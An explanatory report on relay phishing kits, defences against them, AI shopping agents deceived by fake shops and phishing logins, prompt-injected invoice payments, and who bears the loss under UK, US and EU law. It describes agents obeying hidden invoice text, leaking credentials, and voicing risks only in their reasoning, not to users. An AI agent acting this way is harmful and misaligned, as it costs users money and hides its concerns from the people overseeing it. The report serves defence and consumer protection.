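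A model could have written all of the code without running the fraud. eSecurity Planet notes that the findings do not prove that AI made decisions autonomously, and NCC Group describes a person triggering the false prompts. In NCC Group's *News reaction* (2026), the consultant Adam Issa says that criminals are using AI to automate tasks including real-time decisions. The published details of Kitana and Outsider don't support this for the prompts, which human operators choose. Issa also calls AI an "efficiency multiplier" for existing methods, which fits these cases better.

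Sicuranext attributes the code of the fake shops it investigated to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Once the code existed, the criminals built more shops by copying it, which required very little from a model. They pasted the current template for the payment sites 336 times, and the fastest sites took less than 15 minutes to set up.

### How large Kitana is

NCC Group's report mentions 28 further internet addresses with the same pages as the first Kitana server. In the interview, Ashmore said the number was initially 22 and rose to 31 between April and June. The figures may come from different dates, with the report's count falling between Ashmore's two. Ashmore's totals may or may not include the original server.

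Ashmore took the increase as a sign that the developer was still expanding the platform. That is plausible, since NCC Group found recent changes to the code, and the servers stayed active after the open directory disappeared. Part of the increase could also come from better searching, as the analysts learned which features Kitana servers share.

The number of victims can't be calculated from these figures. A server may relay many shops or none, and the 31 servers could belong to one criminal or several. NCC Group gives no total for Kitana's victims or their losses. Sicuranext could count almost 10,000 stolen cards because it had the logs from the criminals' server, which recorded visitors. A similar count for Kitana would require the session records in its control panel, reports from banks, or complaints that investigators could match to its domains.

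## Detecting relayed sessions and making stolen payment data useless

A hotel can look for the lookalike domain that relays its booking site and ask the registrar or hosting company to shut it down, because the hotel can't remove the false payment form itself. Some travellers will enter their card details before the shutdown, so banks and shops also need ways to make stolen details and codes useless.

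### Finding the lookalike domain

A relay can leave a public trace before it has any victims. To avoid browser warnings, a site needs a certificate, a digital document that ties its domain to an encryption key. The companies that issue certificates record them in public Certificate Transparency logs. If a criminal gets a certificate for a misspelling of the hotel's domain, the misspelling will usually appear in a log.

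According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it receives, and monitoring companies scan the logs for names that match their customers' domains. A dishonest log operator could issue the timestamp but leave out the certificate, hiding it from the monitors. Google introduced audits of the timestamps to counter this. A criminal can also evade monitoring without the operator's help by putting the hotel's name in front of an unrelated domain and using a wildcard certificate, which doesn't list the full name.

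NCC Group recommends log monitoring to defend against Kitana, and suggests that businesses register the riskiest lookalike domains themselves. A hotel can't register every misspelling of its name, so it still has to check new lookalike domains as they appear.

A new certificate is weak evidence of fraud. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared 762 Danish phishing domains with popular and little-visited ones, and found that no single feature reliably identified phishing. The study had certificates for only 270 of the phishing domains, probably because its data source was incomplete. Two issuers of free certificates, Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services, accounted for 87.4% of the phishing sites' certificates, but Let's Encrypt alone accounted for 87.6% of those on little-visited sites. About 94% of the phishing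 certificates and 95% of those on little-visited sites had similar lifetimes, mostly around 90 days.

Bolster's *It Passed Every Check. It Was Still the Attack* describes ten months of work for a large US insurer by a company that finds and removes fraudulent sites. Victims reached those sites through manipulated search results and paid advertisements as often as through phishing messages. A hotel that checks only reported emails could therefore miss many of the links. Its staff should also search for the hotel's name as a customer would and check where the advertisements lead.

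Customer complaints come only after someone has paid, but a decoy page can't hide them. Ashmore, the NCC Group analyst, told IT Brew that companies should investigate reports of wrong or missing orders, because these can reveal domains that imitate the brand. For a hotel, the equivalent is a guest who arrives with a confirmation the hotel never issued.

Investigators can use one confirmed domain to find others. NCC Group found the first 22 Kitana addresses by searching for servers with similar certificates, hosting and responses.

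### Why a clean scan proves little

A scanner can check only the page it receives, and a relay may send it a decoy. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes a relay kit that first asks visitors to solve a sliding puzzle. The criminal's server then selects whether to send them to the fraudulent page or a harmless one, and the visitor's browser can't detect that there was an alternative.

In *PhishParrot*, Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025) measured how much a scanner's apparent identity affects phishing detection. Over 21 days, they visited 32,487 suspicious addresses using three scanner setups. The first ran from a US cloud service, as many security tools do. The second used a random combination of browser, country and network. For the third, a language model studied similar past attacks and chose the combination that best matched the likely victim, such as a phone on a home connection in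 Japan. Three phishing detectors then classified the pages, so the results below are given as ranges.

| How the scanner visited | Phishing sites it caught | Harmless sites it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| From a US cloud service | 46.4–61.9% | 45.4–55.2% |
| With a random profile | 50.1–68.0% | 46.0–58.1% |
| With a profile matched to the likely victim | 86.5–95.0% | 82.9–89.6% |

Matching the victim clearly helped, and it cost about $0.002 per address with the cheapest model. But decoys can't explain the whole difference. They should only make a scanner miss fraud, yet the cloud scanner also misjudged about half of the harmless sites.

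A scan can also miss the relay because it checked the wrong address. In some of Bolster's cases, the link led to a real blog with real articles. Only one unlisted address on the blog redirected visitors to the relay, sometimes after a delay of ten to fifteen seconds. A scanner that checked the blog's home page would correctly find nothing wrong. The defender has to open the exact link the victim received, wait for any redirect, and follow it to the final page.

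Several signals are more useful than one if the same trick can't defeat them all. A decoy hides the fraudulent page, but it doesn't change the misspelled domain name, the certificate's date or the advertisement that links to the site. A hotel might put a newly registered misspelling of its domain on a watch list, and have a person visit the site from a home connection if an advertisement under the hotel's name links to it. If a guest also reports a stolen card after using the site, the hotel has good reason to request a takedown even though every scan found nothing.

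### Takedowns for one insurer

Bolster reports that AiTM sites made up 34% of its takedowns for the insurer between August 2025 and May 2026, across nearly 100 phishing sites. The figure comes from a single client, and Bolster sells the service it describes. It covers only what Bolster removed, so it doesn't measure how much of the fraud against the insurer used a relay. The sites also stole login sessions rather than card payments, so the figure can't show how common relays like Kitana are.

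Half of the sites were online for less than one or two days before Bolster detected them. Removing them did not always stop the campaign, because criminals kept using the same blog post to send visitors to new phishing sites. Bolster concludes that the redirecting page is the more valuable target.

Detection is often much slower. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains registered by criminals appeared on a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration. For domains that criminals had hacked, the median was 86 days. These figures aren't directly comparable with Bolster's, because a criminal may register a domain long before using it. The median also varied by brand, from 1.4 days for imitations of the US Postal Service to 440 days for imitations of Microsoft.

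Browser warnings often come too late or not at all. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites that Chrome and other browsers use, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took 4.5 days on average to flag them. A criminal who pays for advertisements can reach many travellers in that time.

### One hotel payment under three kinds of approval

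Suppose a traveller tries to pay €240 for a room on a relayed booking site and types a card number into a fake form. The criminal immediately uses the card to buy a €900 phone from an electronics shop. Whether the fraud succeeds depends on how the bank asks for the cardholder's approval.

| How the bank asks | What the traveller experiences | What happens to the €900 payment |
|---|---|---|
| A texted code with no payment details | The code arrives when expected, and the traveller types it into the false prompt | It goes through |
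| A bank-app prompt with the merchant and amount | The app shows the electronics shop and €900 | It fails if the traveller notices and refuses |
| A passkey for the bank's domain | The passkey doesn't work on the lookalike page | It fails, unless the bank accepts a weaker method instead |

The criminal copies the texted code into the electronics shop's real 3-D Secure page. The bank can check that the code is correct and recent, but it can't tell from the code where the traveller typed it. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026), a study of password logins, points out that an attacker in the middle can forward such a code. A plain "approve" button on the user's phone is even easier to exploit, because the user is already trying to log in and will press it without the attacker relaying anything.

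The bank-app prompt is safer because it shows the payee and amount, so the traveller can check them against the intended payment. European payment rules generally require this and tie the approval to the payee and amount shown, which is called "dynamic linking". The criminal therefore can't use an approval for €240 to the hotel to pay €900 at the electronics shop. A texted code can meet the same rule if the message names the payee and amount and the bank rejects the code for any other payment.

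Dynamic linking still depends on the traveller reading the prompt. Hotel charges often appear under the name of a parent company or a booking service, so an unfamiliar name may not seem suspicious. The criminal could also make the details match by booking another €240 room at the same hotel. European banks may skip the check and its prompt for some payments, including many online purchases under €30.

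Some approvals have no payee or amount. For example, a bank may send a code to confirm that a customer is adding a card to a phone's payment app. A criminal who relays that code adds the card to their own phone and can then use it for many purchases.

With a passkey, the traveller doesn't need to notice anything wrong. When they set one up, their device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. When they approve a payment, the bank's page sends a random challenge. The browser adds the domain it is actually connected to, and the device signs both with the private key. The bank then checks the signature, the challenge and the domain.

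The criminal can forward the bank's challenge to the false page, but that page is on a lookalike domain for which no passkey exists, so the traveller's browser won't offer the bank's passkey. Even if something did produce a signature, it would contain the wrong domain and the bank would reject it.

This protection disappears if the bank lets the customer switch to a texted code. The kit that DomainTools examined relayed Microsoft logins and controlled the part of the page that decides whether to ask for a password or a passkey. A relay with such control can steer the victim towards a login method it can forward. The bank therefore has to turn off the weaker methods, or at least refuse them for unusual payments.

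### Card details in a false form

A passkey login doesn't protect a card number that the traveller types into the wrong page. The passkey might make it impossible to open the hotel's loyalty account through the relay, but many hotels let guests book without logging in. The criminal then has the card number, expiry date and security code, and can try them wherever the bank doesn't ask for further approval.

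Restricting a card number can make it much less useful to a thief. Some banks issue virtual numbers with their own spending limits, and a number capped at €240 can't be used to buy a €900 phone. A single-use number is not enough by itself, because the relay's operator receives it before the hotel does and can use it first. A number that locks to the first shop that charges it has the same weakness. The strongest protection is a number that works only at a merchant the customer has chosen in advance.

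Apple Pay and similar services send the shop a substitute card number and a code that works for only one payment, so the shopper has no card details to type. A fraudster's payment form can still show the service as unavailable and ask for card details, which the shopper should treat as a warning.

### AI agents at fake shops

An AI agent can compare two addresses letter by letter without getting tired, but an early test suggested that agents often didn't. In August 2025, Guardio's *Scamlexity* reported on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can carry out tasks by itself. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, used an AI website builder to create a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there.

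Comet sometimes refused and sometimes asked the user to finish the checkout. In other runs it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio gave no counts, so the test shows only that this could happen. The models behind such browsers have since improved a great deal.

ScamWorld, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, gives more recent results. In its tests, six agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment but only 2% of those aimed at obtaining passwords, card details or wallet access. A relay like Kitana combines the two, because its request for card details looks like a normal payment step, so it isn't clear which rate would apply.

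The agents paid little attention to web addresses. In a comparison using three of the models, hiding the address raised the scams' success rate by only two percentage points. Of the agents' warnings, 3.2% relied on the address alone. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts. This inattention matters more for relays than for ordinary fake shops because most of what an agent reads on a relayed site comes from the real shop, so the address may be the only clue before the payment form.

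A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams helped far more. It cut the share of scams that succeeded by 24 percentage points and the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed by only 3. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

Reading the agent's messages is not a reliable safeguard. In 164 of the 220 cases where an agent noticed a specific risk and went ahead anyway, the concern appeared only in its reasoning, not in its messages to the user.

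Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested the domain check more directly in *CredLeakBench*. They gave seven models a link and login details for invented services, and asked them to sign in. The share of runs in which a model sent sensitive data to a phishing site ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for an old, small Llama model.

GPT-5.6 Luna was the hardest model to deceive in ScamWorld, at 11%, but it leaked data in 49.9% of these runs. The request probably explains much of the difference, because the user had supplied the link and asked for a login, which made the destination seem approved. The services were also invented, so a model couldn't know their real domains unless the researchers provided them.

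Giving GPT-5-mini the official domain and telling it to compare the page's domain with it cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it also completed more genuine logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. Only asking the agent to be careful worked less well, because GPT-5-mini leaked much less but its completion rate for genuine logins fell by 46.9 percentage points.

### Releasing credentials only to the right domain

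A leak rate of 22.4% is still far too high for a bank password, but the model doesn't have to decide where the password is entered. A password manager normally offers a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it, and software can apply the same rule to an agent. When the agent asks to log in, separate software checks the page's domain and, if it matches, fills in the password without showing it to the model. Even a convincing lookalike site won't receive the password, because its domain is different.

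The software should also require an encrypted connection. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain, but in 90.6% of cases with the correct domain and an unencrypted connection. Ahmed and colleagues also tried telling agents to release data only to trusted destinations. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, this reduced leaks by 10.5 percentage points but also reduced completed logins by 56.3 points. They tested the rule only as an instruction, so the result doesn't show how well it would work if it were enforced.

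Cards are harder to protect this way because people use them at many shops. Comet could pay the fake Walmart because the browser's saved card, unlike a saved password, was not tied to one domain. The software would need to keep a list of approved shop domains, like a payee allowlist, and ask the user before releasing the card to a new one. The user should then check the new shop's web address against a known source.

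Any rule based on domains also depends on the browser keeping websites apart. University of Washington researchers studied seven browsers with built-in agents and found that four created ways around the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. In a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas, one site stole information from another site embedded in it. Software that gives a password only to the right domain can't protect that password if a different site can then read the page.

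Blocking a false site doesn't complete the user's original task. For example, the user may still have a real electricity bill to pay even if the link in a phishing email about it is fake. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents would ignore the bad link and log in through the real site instead. The seven models did so in 0% to 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked anything in this test, but it never reached the real site either. GPT-5-mini, the most successful, succeeded in 38.1% of cases when its stored records contained the full login address, compared with 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an earlier email. Saving the full address of each company the agent pays therefore lets the software check links against it and gives the agent a safe way to reach the real site.

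## What to do after a fraudulent payment, and who bears the loss

Suppose a builder emails a homeowner a £400 invoice, and hidden text in the email leads the homeowner's AI agent to pay it using a criminal's bank details. Two days later, the builder phones to ask for the money. How much the homeowner gets back depends partly on how fast they act and whether the law treats the payment as their own decision.

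### The first hour

The homeowner should take these steps in order, using a phone or computer that the agent can't control:

1. Stop the agent, including its scheduled jobs and background tasks. Closing the chat window may not stop them, and an agent that still has the planted text in its context could pay again.
2. Revoke everything the agent can spend with, such as bank logins, access keys, card tokens and open mandates. For a cryptocurrency wallet, this includes any permission for outside programs to withdraw tokens.
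3. Call the bank, card issuer or exchange that handled the payment. Give the amount, time and recipient, explain that an agent made the payment, and ask for a hold or recall.
4. Save what the agent read as well as what it did, before anyone deletes the email or clears the agent's memory.

After an instant transfer, there is no time to work through a long list of revocations before calling the bank, because the criminal may already be emptying the account. If two people are available, one can call while the other revokes access.

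Changing a password doesn't always end an open session or cancel a token that a shop holds. The payment processor Worldpay argues in *Agentic commerce needs trust layer no one owns* that revoking a compromised agent has to work across every party that deals with it. No shared system does this yet, so the owner has to check each service separately. A wallet's signing key can't be cancelled, so if the attacker may have copied it, the owner has to move the remaining money to a new wallet.

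The agent should not investigate its own payment or arrange the refund, since the text that deceived it may still be in its memory. Before restarting the agent, the owner should delete false entries from its memory, remove payees it added, and check for earlier payments to the same account.

### What the payment log leaves out

The bank's record of the £400 payment would probably look like that of a legitimate one. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

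To show that outside text caused the payment, an investigator has to connect the homeowner's request, the text the agent retrieved, the tool call and the transfer. The clearest link is a detail with only one possible source. If the criminal's account number appears in the email and nowhere else in the agent's context, the agent almost certainly took it from the email. The builder also has to confirm that the account isn't theirs, because a supplier may have a legitimate new account.

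Sometimes the planted text contains no such detail, as when a false claim makes an agent choose a worse product. The investigator can then rerun a copy of the agent with test money, with and without the suspicious passage. If the copy pays the criminal in 18 of 20 runs with the passage and in none of 20 without it, the passage very probably caused the original payment. The test is less informative if the developer has changed the model since the payment. The agent's explanation cannot replace this test, because the model may produce a plausible reason afterwards.

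All this depends on saving the right material:

- the original email file and the web page's source, since a screenshot won't show hidden text
- every tool call with its full result, including the time and the source
- the agent's instructions, model version and memory entries
- the approval screen, if there was one, and any mandate, which records what the user allowed but not what the agent read

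The saved copy of a web page should be the version the agent received, because a later visitor may get a different one, especially if the site uses decoys. After a relayed session, the shopper should save the full address from the browser's history, the advertisement or message that led there, and the bank's text message, which may show the shop and amount the code was meant to approve.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six large banks want each purchase to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave, and what happened before and after payment. To expose an injection, the record would have to include the text the agent read. The agent's developer often holds that text, which may include private emails, so customers may not want their bank to receive it routinely. The developer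 could instead give the bank a hash of the text and disclose the text itself only in a dispute. The bank could then check the text against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

### Getting the money back

A customer who paid by card can ask the issuer for a refund or a chargeback, usually within about 120 days. The issuer may reject a dispute filed for the wrong reason, such as one that claims a criminal stole the card details when the problem is that a shop never delivered. For purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000 on a UK credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes the card company share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract. This could help someone who paid £400 to a fake shop, though paying through an intermediary can break the legal link between the card company and the seller.

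After a fraudulent bank transfer, the receiving bank can freeze any money the criminal has not yet moved. Under UK and EU rules, a bank that pays the account number it was given generally counts as having paid correctly, even if the number was wrong. It must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

After a cryptocurrency payment, the owner can trace the funds on the public blockchain and send the transaction's identifier to any exchange that receives the funds. An exchange or token issuer that can freeze them may want a police request first. If the funds aren't frozen, recovery depends on whether the thief returns them, as it did in the Bankrbot case. Victims should be wary of "recovery services" that charge a fee in advance, since many are also frauds.

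If nobody can retrieve the stolen money, the victim may still have a legal right to a refund from the bank.

### When the law requires a refund

US, UK and EU law all first ask whether the customer authorised the payment. If the customer didn't, the bank normally has to refund most or all of it. If the customer did, the three systems differ widely, even when a criminal tricked the customer into paying.

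In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and the consumer may bear the full loss from transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first theft. Regulation Z caps the loss from unauthorised credit card use at $50. Neither regulation generally entitles consumers to a refund if a criminal persuades them to send a bank transfer.

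In the United Kingdom, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a transfer. Linklaters' *Unlocking the future of payments* notes that the reimbursement requirement covers Faster Payments, which carries most of this fraud.

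The sending and receiving banks split the cost of reimbursement equally, up to £85,000 per claim, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*. The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the customer is vulnerable, and may refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent. Banks reimbursed £112 million in the first nine months, as Middleton, Kopra and French report in *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*.

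The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires a similar next-day refund for unauthorised payments. The customer bears at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. PSD2 has no general refund rule for payments that customers were tricked into making. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the customer if the two don't match. A bank that fails to do so may have to refund the loss.

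EU lawmakers agreed on replacement rules in November 2025, but these include a transition period and don't apply yet. They will require refunds when a criminal poses as the customer's own bank. According to the European Parliament's summary of the deal, a payment would also count as unauthorised if a fraudster initiated or changed it.

### A £400 loss in three versions

We can compare the homeowner's loss with two others of the same size. In the first, the homeowner reads the forged invoice and makes the bank transfer themselves. In the second, they book a hotel through a relayed site, and the criminal uses their card details to buy a £400 phone.

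| What happened | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deceived person makes a bank transfer | £300 to £400 back | Usually no right to a refund | Usually no right to a refund |
| A deceived agent makes the same transfer within its limits | Unclear | Unclear, but the bank has the stronger argument | Unclear |
| A criminal uses card details from a relayed session | Normally £400 back | All but $50 at most, if reported promptly | All but €50 at most, unless grossly negligent |

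The law is most settled in the case of the stolen card. The homeowner meant to pay a hotel and never agreed to buy a phone. Under both UK and EU rules, a record that the correct code was entered does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. A bank might argue that the homeowner was grossly negligent to enter the code when the message named an electronics shop, but UK rules protect customers from losses on most online purchases even after gross negligence, as long as they did not act fraudulently.

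Liability for the transfer made in person is also fairly settled, but it depends on where the homeowner lives. A British bank has to reimburse the transfer because a criminal deceived the customer. In the EU, even the incoming rule on impersonation would not clearly help the homeowner, because the criminal posed as a builder and not as the bank.

### When the criminal deceives software

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), Arzu Abbasova's analysis for the British security think tank RUSI, describes a similar case. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. An emailed invoice contains hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

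The business could first claim that the payment was unauthorised. UK law allows a customer to consent in advance, without approving each transaction, so the bank can reply that the business consented when it set up the agent. RUSI argues that permission to settle an invoice is not necessarily permission to follow malicious instructions inside it. An agent that may pay only existing suppliers' verified accounts has much narrower authority than one that may choose the recipient. The rules don't specify which kind of authority a customer grants by connecting an agent.

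The business could instead claim reimbursement for APP fraud, since the scheme covers microenterprises as well as consumers and charities. But the rules define the fraud as dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the criminal manipulated software. RUSI concludes that the payment falls into a grey area. A bank could defeat a claim for an unauthorised payment by arguing that the payment was authorised, then defeat a claim for APP fraud by arguing that the criminal deceived no human.

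That result would be hard to defend, since the business would lose protection just for delegating a task it could have done itself. The business could also reasonably argue that it held a false belief about where its money was going, because it expected its agent to pay the real supplier, and that the criminal's dishonesty caused that belief. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the reimbursement scheme, refers more broadly to payments made after fraud or dishonesty. But a customer can't count on winning this argument until a court, ombudsman or regulator decides the point.

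In the United States, the bank can argue that a transfer made by an AI agent wasn't unauthorised under Regulation E. If the agent is the customer's tool, the customer initiated the transfer. If the agent, or the company behind it, counts as another person to whom the customer gave a card, password or other means of access, its transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that it no longer has permission. Calling the bank to withdraw the agent's permission therefore also improves the customer's legal position if the agent pays again.

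The customer can reply that it was the criminal who initiated the transfer. The regulation's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's means of access through fraud. But the criminal never had the password, and the agent used it with permission. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, concludes in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* that existing consumer rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents.

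EU customers face much the same question about consent as British customers, but without the APP scheme. The incoming rule on payments that a fraudster "changes" could help if it covers a change made through an agent, but its drafters were mainly concerned with people. The name check is also weaker when an agent submits the transfer, because the warning about a mismatched name may go only to the agent. The agent's software should stop the payment whenever it receives such a warning.

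The British definition fits much better in cases where a person was deceived. Callsign, which sells fraud detection to banks, describes a criminal who persuades a customer to have an agent make a payment. The agent follows the customer's order, but the fraud led the customer to give it. The definition also fits a shopper who pays a fake shop by bank transfer after an AI assistant recommends it. RUSI describes how ChatGPT's answers included sites imitating the shoe brand Russell & Bromley after the brand's new owner had taken down the real website.

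If a shop's false claim leads an agent to buy an overpriced product while acting "entirely within the user's instructions", as the law firm Hogan Lovells puts it, the customer probably can't claim a refund for an unauthorised payment. Their claim would instead be against the seller, for misrepresentation.

Larger businesses have less protection in all of these cases. Regulation E covers only consumers, and Britain's APP scheme excludes companies larger than a microenterprise. A US company that loses $88,000 to a forged invoice would usually have to rely on its contract with the bank and on commercial law, which puts the loss on the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure.

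Someone who lets an agent pay bills can strengthen a later refund claim by writing down exactly what it may do. If the instruction was "Pay the builder's invoice to the account I have saved", a payment to a different account looks unauthorised, whereas "Deal with my invoices" makes it much easier for the bank to argue that the customer authorised the payment. Registering the agent through a method the bank accepts also helps, because sharing a password may break the account's terms and give the bank another reason to refuse a refund.

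### The six banks and their critics

Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, in September 2026. The banks warn that "consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests" (quoted in *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, 2026). They say that customers fear agents will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose money to fraud, and that customers don't know who would protect them.

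The banks object to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and to agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want the parties to a payment to know when an agent is involved, and they want agents to be more open about how they make decisions. *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026) adds that the banks expect a surge in chargebacks and disputes for merchants, and think consumers are in danger when it is unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions.

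These concerns are sensible, but the banks also have a financial interest in sharing the cost of refunds with AI companies. One of the six, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, had already written in *Our approach to adopting AI* (2025) that it "may not be responsible" for external agents that customers choose to use. The joint paper may also have limited influence on the technology, since payment companies and other financial technology firms are already pressing ahead, as Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*

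*US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (Digital Royalty, 2026) reports that some US banks hold customers responsible for an outside AI agent's actions, including Citi, PNC and Citizens, which announced this in November. RUSI reports that JPMorgan's head, Jamie Dimon, had warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risk of a "liability transfer".

A bank's announcement can't take away a right that Regulation E gives, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids agreements that waive consumers' rights under it. The announcement matters where the law is unclear, since the bank decides the claim first and a customer who disagrees has to complain or sue. Regulators have started to examine these policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

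The payment networks have mostly responded with better identification and records. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products to manage the risk from agents and are working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. Mastercard has also developed a signed record with Google, which its *Verifiable Intent* presents as a source of facts for all sides when something goes wrong. This record could disprove a false claim by a customer or a shop. In the builder's case, it would help the homeowner only if it named the builder's real account.

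The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists American Express's April 2026 programme as the first in which a card scheme protects purchases made by AI agents. A contractual promise like this can cover customers before the law is updated, but whether it covers a purchase caused by prompt injection depends on its terms.

Consumer groups want banks to bear more of the loss. In the United States, the National Consumer Law Center and Consumer Reports have supported the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that would extend refund rights to people whom criminals trick into sending money. The bill predates the rapid growth in spending by AI agents. If Congress passed it with wording that refers to a deceived consumer, American courts, like British ones, would face the question of whether deceiving a consumer's software counts as deceiving the consumer.

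PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an agent with a wallet has no legal responsibility under existing US law, so a victim has to claim against a person or company. The victim might sue the agent's developer for negligence or breach of contract, but the developer's terms may limit its liability, and few people would sue over £400. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026, compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a stolen payment.

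British authorities are the furthest along in preparing an answer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). On November 25, Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA had warned in new guidance that agents can blur the protections consumers receive. The Treasury was due to respond before the end of 2026 to a consultation that includes agent payments, but The Payments Association expects the FCA's policy statements only in 2027 or 2028.
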